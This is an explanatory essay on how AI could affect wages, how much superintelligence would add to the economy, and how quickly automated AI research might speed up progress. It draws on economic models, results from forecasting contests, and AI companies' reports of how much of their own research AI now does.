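In their model, automation can lower wages only if physical work's share of jobs rises. A lasting shift from office jobs to physical ones would therefore be an early reason to worry, even while average pay was still growing. In the evidence they reviewed in 2025, physical work's share was stable or falling.

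Korinek and colleagues are more optimistic about people who already do physical work, partly because their model makes it hard for others to move into those jobs. In their extreme scenario, output rises by 32% but employment outside knowledge work grows by only about 14%, so pay there rises sharply. Retraining programmes would help displaced office workers, such as an accountant who becomes an electrician, but would make the pay of existing electricians rise less.

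### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what would happen if machines could eventually do every task that people do. They find that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation lowers wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, while investment raises them by giving people more machines to work with.

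The simulation starts with machines doing 61% of tasks. By its formula, raising that share to 70% with the same stock of machines would cut the wage by about 17%. If the stock doubled at the same time, the wage would rise by about 56%.

Wages reach their lowest point when machines can do so many tasks that there aren't enough machines to do them all. Firms then use people and machines for the same work, so an extra worker is worth only as much as an extra machine. This happens once machines can do about 82% of tasks with the starting stock of machines, or about 90% with twice as many. The lowest wage is about 36% of the starting wage.

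Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures. In one, technology automates a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising. In another, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. In a third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three years. In both cases of full automation, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages do not recover.

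The fourth future starts with a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, and leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse at first, but investment continues, and after about nine years machines are plentiful enough for wages to start rising again. Even a temporary collapse could ruin people, since a worker who was 55 when it began would be 64 when wages started to recover.

These simple models treat all workers as identical and assume that a machine can replace a person as soon as the technology exists, so the fall of nearly two-thirds in everyone's pay is not a forecast. Still, they show how the same automation that raises wages over 50 years could lower them if it happened in five, because firms couldn't build enough machines in time.

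### Can people keep work that AI does better?

People can keep jobs that AI does better as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an AI can settle 20 insurance claims with an hour of computing power, while a clerk settles two in an hour. If a drug company would pay $1,000 for the same hour to search for new medicines, the insurer has to match that price, and each claim the AI settles costs the insurer $50. The clerk can therefore earn up to $100 an hour.

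This is comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself. The AI is better than the clerk at both jobs, but its advantage is greater in drug research. Comparative advantage gives the clerk something useful to do, but puts no floor under her pay. The most she can earn is

price of an hour of computing power × (claims she settles per hour ÷ claims the AI settles per hour)

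If chipmakers expand and the price of computing power falls to $100 an hour, an AI-settled claim costs $5, and the clerk can earn at most $10 an hour. If computing power falls to $20 an hour, she can earn at most $2. A better AI has the same effect. If it could settle 200 claims an hour and computing power still cost $1,000 an hour, the clerk could again earn at most $10 an hour.

At $2 an hour she would still have a comparative advantage in settling claims, but she couldn't live on that wage. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) points out that before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce and people were plentiful, so most people earned barely enough to survive. Labour became valuable when it was the scarce input, and it could stop being scarce if machines became a full substitute for it.

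### Wages after AGI

How far wages would fall depends on the price of computing power. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which AGI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo concludes that a worker's pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace her, or less if her work isn't worth automating.

The clerk's limit applies here too, but Restrepo expects it to stop falling. His model assumes that an economy with twice as much computing power can eventually produce about twice as much of everything, so an extra hour of computing never becomes worthless. He also assumes that AI eventually stops getting more efficient. If either assumption is wrong, wages could keep falling.

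Even in Restrepo's model, workers would get a shrinking share of the economy. If the world's computing power were 100 times that of all human workers, workers would receive at most 1/101 of total income, or about 1%. They wouldn't necessarily be poor, since 1% of an enormous economy could be more than 60% of today's economy. But growth would no longer raise their pay, so to benefit from it they would need to own some of the computing power or receive some of its income through taxes.

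Restrepo also expects the path to AGI to be rough for some occupations if AI's abilities are what holds automation back. Pay for an essential task may soar while only people can do it, but that pay drops suddenly when AI learns the task. Students choosing a career should therefore be cautious about a job that pays extremely well only because AI can't do it yet.

### The case against falling wages

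Restrepo argues that AGI would leave workers as a group better off than before. If some workers set up a zone without AGI, they could produce what they produced before it arrived, so they would have no reason to work in the AGI economy for less. Competition would then keep total pay at least as high as it was before AGI.

As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument works only if skills and computing power are the only scarce resources. A real no-AGI zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that receives 10% of income, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even in their slow scenario.

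Workers could also lose most of their pay even if Restrepo's guarantee holds. In Korinek and Suh's model, the bottom wage after full automation is exactly what a person could produce with no machines. That satisfies Restrepo's argument, since workers in a no-AGI zone without machines could earn no more. Today's workers earn far more than that because they have a lot of equipment.

The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning make a stronger argument in a 2019 paper that Korinek and colleagues discuss. They showed that new technology can't lower the average wage if investors keep supplying capital at an unchanged return. If the owners of capital earn no more per dollar invested, the rest of the gains must go to workers. Some workers can still lose, but other workers' gains outweigh those losses.

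Korinek and colleagues tested how much wages depend on how easily the economy can build more chips, power stations and other equipment. In the extreme scenario, with the same AI in each case, the average wage in 2030 is 30% higher than without AI if capital is available at an unchanged return. It is 9.7% higher under their main assumption and 9.2% lower if capital is much harder to supply.

The critics are therefore probably right about slow automation, which gives investment time to catch up, but they are less convincing about full automation. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the return on capital more than triples because any new machine can do a worker's job, and it stays high however many machines people build. This makes the return on capital a useful indicator. If it stayed close to normal while AI spread, workers would probably be getting most of the gains.

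### Which scenario fits which system?

The modest scenario is closest to today's AI. It assumes that AI could affect about a third of knowledge work by 2030, up from the paper's estimate of about 22%, which is based on how people used Claude in late 2025. Models wouldn't have to improve much, and firms would adopt them slowly. Because people don't yet use AI for everything it could do, widespread adoption of today's systems might have larger effects than this scenario does.

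The substantial scenario fits a system more capable than today's AI but less capable than a drop-in remote worker. AI could affect about half of knowledge work, and people would use it for less than half of that work. Someone would still have to divide jobs into tasks and do the ones AI couldn't.

The extreme scenario is the nearest match for a drop-in remote worker. In it, AI could affect about 80% of knowledge work and would usually do that work alone, while people kept doing physical work. Anthropic expects that reaching this point by 2030 would probably require recursive self-improvement. If a drop-in worker arrived only in 2029, firms would need time to adopt it, so the same effects might come in the mid-2030s. Slower adoption would give workers more time to move and investors more time to build. In Korinek and Suh's harsher "burst of automation" scenario, this kind of AI spreads too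 fast for investment to keep up.

None of the 2030 scenarios covers an intermediate superintelligence. It would be better than people at almost all economically meaningful work, so once it could build and run enough robots, former office workers couldn't count on physical jobs for long. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and Restrepo's analysis are better guides to that economy. Any remaining wages would depend heavily on the work people reserved for each other. Korinek and Suh find that if society kept enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

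## What would superintelligence add?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, output eventually grows much faster than any large economy has sustained, even though the machines do only what people can already do. Growth is so fast because the number of workers no longer limits output, and firms can build more machines whenever that is profitable. An economy could therefore get much of what people hope for from superintelligence without it.

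Suppose a construction company could have either a thousand copies of an AI as good as its best architect, or one AI far better than any architect who ever lived. The copies could design a thousand blocks of flats at once. The better AI might find a way to build every block for half the price, or it might find that good architects already know nearly everything worth knowing about flats. How much superintelligence would add depends on which of these two outcomes is more typical of the economy.

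### When a little more ability goes a long way

On Second Thoughts, Newman argues that ability matters most in complex projects because its effects multiply. People break a big task into smaller ones until each is simple enough to do in a single step, so

total time = number of steps × time per step

A weak programmer might choose a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long on each step, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more than two levels, since a company plans the work of departments, which plan the work of teams. If better workers made each of five levels 1.25 times as fast, the whole project would go about three times as fast.

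Newman's example is an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour. How far does the fly travel before the bicycles meet? One method is to calculate each leg of its journey (12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on) and sum the infinite series. The other is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A child who can't sum the series will never finish the first method but could still use the second.

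According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered the puzzle at once and then explained that he had summed the series. Newman admits he isn't sure how this affects his theory. Enough speed may make up for a clumsy plan, and AI already has a large advantage in speed.

Because errors add up over a long job, small gains in ability can also make a project feasible when it wasn't before. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 40-step plan without a mistake only about 13% of the time. A somewhat better worker who finds a 20-step plan and gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds about 67% of the time. An employer would never give the project to the first worker but might regularly give it to the second.

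By this reasoning, superintelligence would matter most for complex work that nobody has done before, and least for routine work, where people already know a short plan and rarely fail at a step. But Newman can't say how much it would matter even in AI research, where he thinks a superintelligent AI might be three times as productive as human researchers or a thousand times. The lower figure would be right if researchers mostly have to do a lot of straightforward work before they have enough information for the next advance, and the higher if they keep missing breakthroughs they could have made with the data they already have.

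History has examples of both. Physicists generally think somebody else would soon have found special relativity if Albert Einstein hadn't, because experiments were already pointing to it. General relativity, his theory of gravity, might have taken much longer without him, because no observation of the time required it. Anyone who looked carefully enough at plants and animals might also have found Charles Darwin's theory of evolution. Still, Newman doubts that a million Einsteins would achieve a million times as much as one, since they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

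### Could people already be close to the limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, described intelligence in March 2026 as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, rather than something like height that could increase forever. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, he compared improving it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

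A simple case shows why such a bound might exist. Someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best estimate of its chance of landing heads is about 60%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. A careless person might do worse, but a genius who knows nothing else about the coin can't do better. To halve the error, the genius needs another 300 tosses.

We can know that a bound exists without knowing how close people are to it. If experts already extract 80% of the useful information in their data, a perfect reasoner would extract only a quarter more, but if they extract 1%, it would extract a hundred times as much. Chollet thinks smart people are fairly close to the bound. He accepts that machines also have faster processing and perfect recall, but argues that people get most of these benefits from tools such as computers.

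AI's advantage over people seems to vary with the kind of problem. Newman points out that computers are vastly better than people at multiplying large numbers but have a smaller lead at chess, where they mostly choose openings that people have played for decades. Smith similarly notes that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he discusses mathematics but like any other bright person when he recommends a restaurant. This may be because there is very little to know about choosing a restaurant.

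Mathematics is the best evidence against Chollet's view. A proof needs no new measurements, so people who already had the necessary axioms and definitions could in principle have found every proof that AI found in 2026. Evidently, mathematicians still had much more to work out from those axioms and definitions. How much superintelligence would add to the economy depends on how much economic work is like mathematics in this respect.

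Most businesses can measure the world they deal with only roughly. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts. In chaotic systems, even much more accurate measurements help only a little. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. A superintelligence could make the best use of those measurements, but it couldn't tell a farmer whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

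### Are forecasters near the limit?

In a passage that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore make the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

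The idea has a precise form. Let q be the best probability anyone could give an event with the available information, and f the forecaster's probability. A common way to measure the error is to take the squared difference between f and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average this comes to

expected error = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

A better forecaster can reduce only the second part. If q is 70% and a good forecaster says 60%, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and get 0.21, less than 5% lower.

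But more information can change q. Polls might give a candidate a 70% chance, while somebody who had also read every local newspaper might reasonably say 85%. The irreducible part would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.13. So a forecaster could do much better just by reading more, without being any cleverer.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has been comparing AI with people since 2024. In each contest, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best AI bots. For a question where the event happens, the bots' score is

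100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the event 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would score about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
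| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. In September, AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

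So far these results fit the prediction, since AI has caught up with a trained team but hasn't clearly overtaken it. But the contests cover much more than geopolitics. The spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver, what petrol would cost in April and how warm March would be. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no ones, though the samples were small. If most geopolitical questions have yes-or-no answers, the overall score could overstate the bots' skill at geopolitics.

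Other tests of whether AI has matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, are less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, announced in July 2026, relies on human forecasts from 2024, adjusted statistically to make them comparable. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *Not So Fast* that AI hasn't matched them in its work for clients, but its sample is small and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

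A tie also can't show that both sides are near the limit, because two equally bad teams would tie too. Comparing forecasters with betting markets gives a better indication. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested, including AI systems and the superforecasters' median forecast, had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. One would expect this if the price already reflected nearly all the public information about an event.

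In at least one subject, however, forecasters are not at the limit. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Random errors should fall in both directions, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a better forecaster could have avoided some of them.

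Future contests should provide stronger evidence. The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then by one point over the summer. If the score stays near zero while models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. A score of +10 for several seasons, including on political questions, would be hard for them to explain.

AI forecasts can be valuable even if they never become more accurate than those of the best people. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes AI's success mainly to how much research it can do. He says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's agent read election results in Amharic from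 the website of Ethiopia's election board. A manufacturer could use such agents to estimate every month which of its 5,000 suppliers might go bankrupt, which no company would pay superforecasters to do.

Quantity doesn't always make up for quality. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Managers also usually want to know what will happen if they do something, such as raise their prices. About a year ago, AI did much worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts who spoke to Alexander thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

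### Three gains that don't need a genius

Smith thinks Chollet may be right that people are near the limit of individual reasoning. Smith still expects AI to transform the economy, because it combines roughly human-level reasoning with computer abilities that people lack.

The most obvious advantage is replication. The number of people available to think about a problem depends on birth rates, which are falling in most of the world, but a country can add AI workers by spending part of its income on data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. Robots could extend the same advantage to physical work, and they don't need to contain the computers that control them. A data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

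Another gain would come from knowledge spread across a firm's workers. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody at Zeiss knows how the company makes them, because hundreds of employees each know a few tricks and may not notice that they use them. A rival can't get this knowledge by copying a blueprint or hiring a few engineers.

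An AI could learn such tricks by watching everyone at once. Smith imagines an American refinery for rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Its workers would wear glasses and gloves that recorded what they did, and sensors would monitor the plant. The AI would suggest hundreds of small changes, keep the ones that worked and try again. Chinese refiners took about four decades to develop their techniques. If an American firm could learn five times as fast, a speed Smith uses only as an illustration, it would catch up with their present methods in about eight years.

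This needs a lot of memory and patience but no brilliant insight. It also takes time at the refinery, because each change has to run long enough to show whether it works. More intelligence would help only by reducing the number of bad suggestions. Smith notes that firms might spend less on inventing new processes if rivals could catch up this easily.

His last example is what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that people could exploit but that are too complicated for anyone to understand or explain. Linguists looked for decades for simple rules that would let a computer hold a conversation. Language models now converse well, though nobody can write down how they do it. Smith suspects that plasma (the hot gas inside a fusion reactor), turbulence in air and perhaps whole economies might also follow laws of this kind. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are an existing example, since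 biologists can use them without a short formula that explains them.

If cloud laws are common, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with good tools could do nearly as well as AI. Scientists can share only ideas they can put into words or equations, and a pattern with a million parts is too big for either. But then Smith's last gain isn't clearly separate from superintelligence. An AI that could control plasma in ways no team of physicists could understand would be far better than people in that field, whether its advantage came from reasoning or from memory. Replication and process knowledge are better examples of what AI at a roughly human level could do.

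Cloud laws would also be easier to use in some fields than in others. An engineer who doesn't understand how an AI controls a reactor can still see whether the plasma stays hot. A finance minister who is advised to raise taxes without being told why would have to wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then might not be sure.

### Is research the most valuable use of AI?

Many leaders of AI companies expect the largest gains to come from science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may surpass everything else. If they are right, greater intelligence should be very valuable, because research is full of the complex and unfamiliar problems that Newman has in mind.

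Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes this with figures for the US economy from 1988 to 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Formal research accounted for about a fifth of that growth, with private firms and public research each contributing about 0.2 percentage points. About half came from giving workers more equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning through practice and the spread of existing knowledge between firms.

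A 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI estimates is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. An AI that could do ordinary jobs would therefore raise output more than one that could only do research, and neither would have to be smarter than people.

Still, these figures imply that an extra hour of research is worth more than an extra hour of ordinary work. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. If the total effect of labour in general is only five times as large, an extra dollar spent on research adds about four times as much to output as an extra dollar spent on ordinary labour. But the company that pays for research doesn't receive most of this benefit, because other firms copy its discoveries. Companies may therefore use AI mainly for ordinary work even where society would gain more from research.

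Epoch AI's accounting probably also understates how much research contributes to growth. Firms could buy computers only because somebody had invented them, so some of the growth that the accounting attributes to equipment depended on earlier discoveries. In the standard theory of economic growth, better technology leads firms to invest more until the return on capital falls back to normal. If workers receive 60% of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6).

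| Yearly improvement in technology that came from research | Contribution to growth in output per hour, including extra investment | Share of the 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points (Epoch AI's estimate) | 0.67 points | 35% |
| 0.8 points (all the improvement in technology) | 1.33 points | 70% |

The second row uses an assumption that some influential growth economists make and that Epoch AI calls unsupported. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows. Research would then matter much more than a one-fifth share of growth implies, but ordinary automation would still matter. Both calculations also describe research by people, so they can't show whether a superintelligence would make the same discoveries sooner or make some that people never would.

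Epoch AI also argues that an AI able to do a whole research job could already do most other jobs. It reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. A research AI would therefore need robots or human assistants, as well as the ability to manage a long project.

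AI has since proved famous theorems while most office workers still have their jobs, so at least one kind of research came before broad automation. But mathematics is unusual because it needs no physical experiments. In medicine and engineering, Epoch AI's order, with broad automation before research, still seems more likely.

### What limits each goal?

Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, and the answer depends on how much land it has. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its mice to grow old gains little from a cleverer scientist.

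The essay lists several things that could hold intelligence back: the speed of experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects these to matter most at first. Over time, he thinks, a very intelligent AI would find ways around many of them, for example by inventing faster experiments, though it could never get around physics. Goals differ a lot in which limit matters most:

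| Goal | Main limit | Effect of many more copies | Effect of much greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine services | Number of workers and machines | Large | Small |
| Refining metals more cheaply | Trials in a working plant | Large where sites can share results | Moderate |
| New drugs | Tests on patients | Moderate | Large, if it improves the choice of drugs to test |
| New theories in physics | Ideas and experiments | Small once enough people are working on the problem | Possibly very large |

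These ratings are judgments, and the last row is the least certain.

In routine services, people already know how to do the work well. A care home with too few staff needs more carers. Its residents would notice little difference between a robot as sensible as a good nurse and one that could also discover new physics. The extra intelligence would also add little to most cleaning, delivery and bookkeeping. A superintelligence could still help indirectly, by designing a cheaper robot or preventing the illnesses that bring people into care.

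Drug development shows the difference between adding more AIs and adding a more intelligent one. Suppose a country has enough volunteers and hospitals to test 100 new drugs a year, and one in ten proves safe and effective, so it gets ten new drugs a year. A million more AI chemists of ordinary ability could suggest thousands of other candidates, but the hospitals could still test only 100 a year. If a more intelligent AI chose candidates so well that half of them worked, the country would get 50 new drugs a year from the same number of tests.

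Even perfect choices would produce only 100 new drugs a year, ten times as many as before, and patients would still wait eight years for the first of them. To do better, the AI would have to change the tests, perhaps by finding a signal in the blood that shows within weeks whether a drug will work. Researchers would need to follow patients for years before they could trust that signal, but afterwards every test that used it would be faster. Amodei has this kind of workaround in mind when he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. For that to happen, many such workarounds would have to succeed, and regulators would have to accept them quickly.

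Physics has the widest range of plausible outcomes. Newman suspects that the world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas ready to be found, in which case a million more would add little. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass, in 1964. They couldn't confirm that it existed until 2012, after thousands of people had built a 27-kilometre collider, and more theorists wouldn't have sped up the construction.

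A superintelligence might sometimes avoid the need for a collider by finding a cheaper experiment, or a theory that explains existing measurements so well that physicists know exactly where to look next. Einstein developed general relativity with very little new data, which is the best reason to take this possibility seriously. But the theory's history is a reason not to expect an immediate effect on the economy. Einstein published it in 1915, and its first large commercial use, correcting the clocks on navigation satellites, came more than 60 years later, after engineers had developed rockets, atomic clocks and computers.

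## How long could the intermediate stage last?

Suppose the first drop-in remote worker goes on sale in January 2029, and a hospital wants it to handle billing, appointments and insurance claims. Even with little reorganisation, the hospital needs 18 months to agree a contract, test the system on old claims and satisfy its lawyers. It would still be testing if superintelligence arrived in September 2029, but if superintelligence arrived in 2049, a generation of hospital clerks would already have worked alongside drop-in workers or lost their jobs to them.

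If the gap were only eight months, few of the effects of intermediate systems on output and wages would occur before something much more powerful arrived. Investors would also have no time to build the equipment that keeps wages up in Korinek and Suh's slower simulations. If the gap were 20 years, intermediate systems would shape the economy for most of a working life.

People who expect the intermediate stage to be short usually point to AI research, because an AI that can do that job can help build its successor.

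### A feedback loop in AI research

Developers improve their models partly by buying more chips and partly by improving software, which here means algorithms, data and training methods. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled. A company can use better software almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build, so most theories of very fast progress focus on software.

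Once AI can do the research, more efficient software also provides more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. But people tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

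To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime and does the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
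|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 341 years |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stayed at 2, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 14 months. That's impossible, so r would have to fall eventually, or something other than researchers would run short. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated AI researcher from a superintelligence, so we couldn't predict when superintelligence would arrive even if we knew r exactly.

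### How large is r?

The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, with values like these, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else got in the way.

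The two ends of that range lead to very different outcomes, though. In the simple model above, with r at 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is about 130 times as efficient. With r at 1.2, the same speed-up requires software to become a million times as efficient, and it might reach its limits long before that.

The estimates are uncertain because researchers have poor data on both efficiency and the research that produced it. If both grow steadily, then

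r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in research)

where a tripling counts as 3. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the published figures. One estimate has efficiency tripling each year in the first stage of training, and another has it growing tenfold across all stages. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Those figures give the following values of r:

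| Yearly growth in efficiency | If research doubles each year | If research triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Counting chips instead of people lowers r further. The supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with a yearly tripling of efficiency, that gives an r of 0.9, at which progress would gradually slow down.

Even a value well above 1 isn't enough while people still do part of the research, because doubling software efficiency then helps less than doubling the research workforce would. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by estimating how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI's scores on many tests, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point added at least 15%. Their rough estimate for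 the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. This estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the figure is rising.

### Chips, training runs and other limits

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to research output. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then raises output by only 41% (a factor of 2^0.5), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. If r were 2, every doubling would take the same amount of time, so progress would no longer accelerate. If r were 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the one before, whereas without the chip shortage it would take 21% less time.

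If extra researchers were useless without extra chips, each doubling would take 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 41% longer even with r at 2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In its main model they largely can, but in an alternative model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they hardly can. The data were too limited to choose between the two models.

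The disagreement is mostly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If training methods that work on a small model also work on one a thousand times larger, large numbers of AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. But some methods that help small models don't help large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to some extent, and that AI might find better ways to do it.

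In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin gives reasons to expect chips to matter a lot. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands, but progress has not become radically faster. One researcher told him that parts of a machine-learning PhD that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools. These gains have only kept progress roughly constant, because the remaining problems are harder and need bigger experiments.

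The largest training runs can also last three months or more. If every new generation of models needed one, a company could produce only about four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs.

The weak links that limit economic growth could also appear in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software gains that let a company run more AI researchers from gains that let AI do more kinds of research task. More copies add little if people must still do an essential part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give a related example, in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. If both use the same amount of computing power at first, cutting one's use to zero would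 only double overall efficiency. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much work.

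Anthropic itself thinks these figures exaggerate the gain. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

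AI's research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A second model, which was given the outcome of the session, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

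AI can also run a whole project if someone defines the goal. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it for about $18,000, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

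The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day of human work. That figure measures running time rather than results. OpenAI also says that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

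In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He can see models and data that outsiders can't, so his statement deserves some weight, but the essay includes no measurement of the change.

Independent evidence points to a smaller effect. A METR study of programmers found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. In November, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, only slightly less than the four months Anthropic reported in June. But METR's estimate is based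 on models released over many months, so it would be slow to reflect a change that began in the summer.

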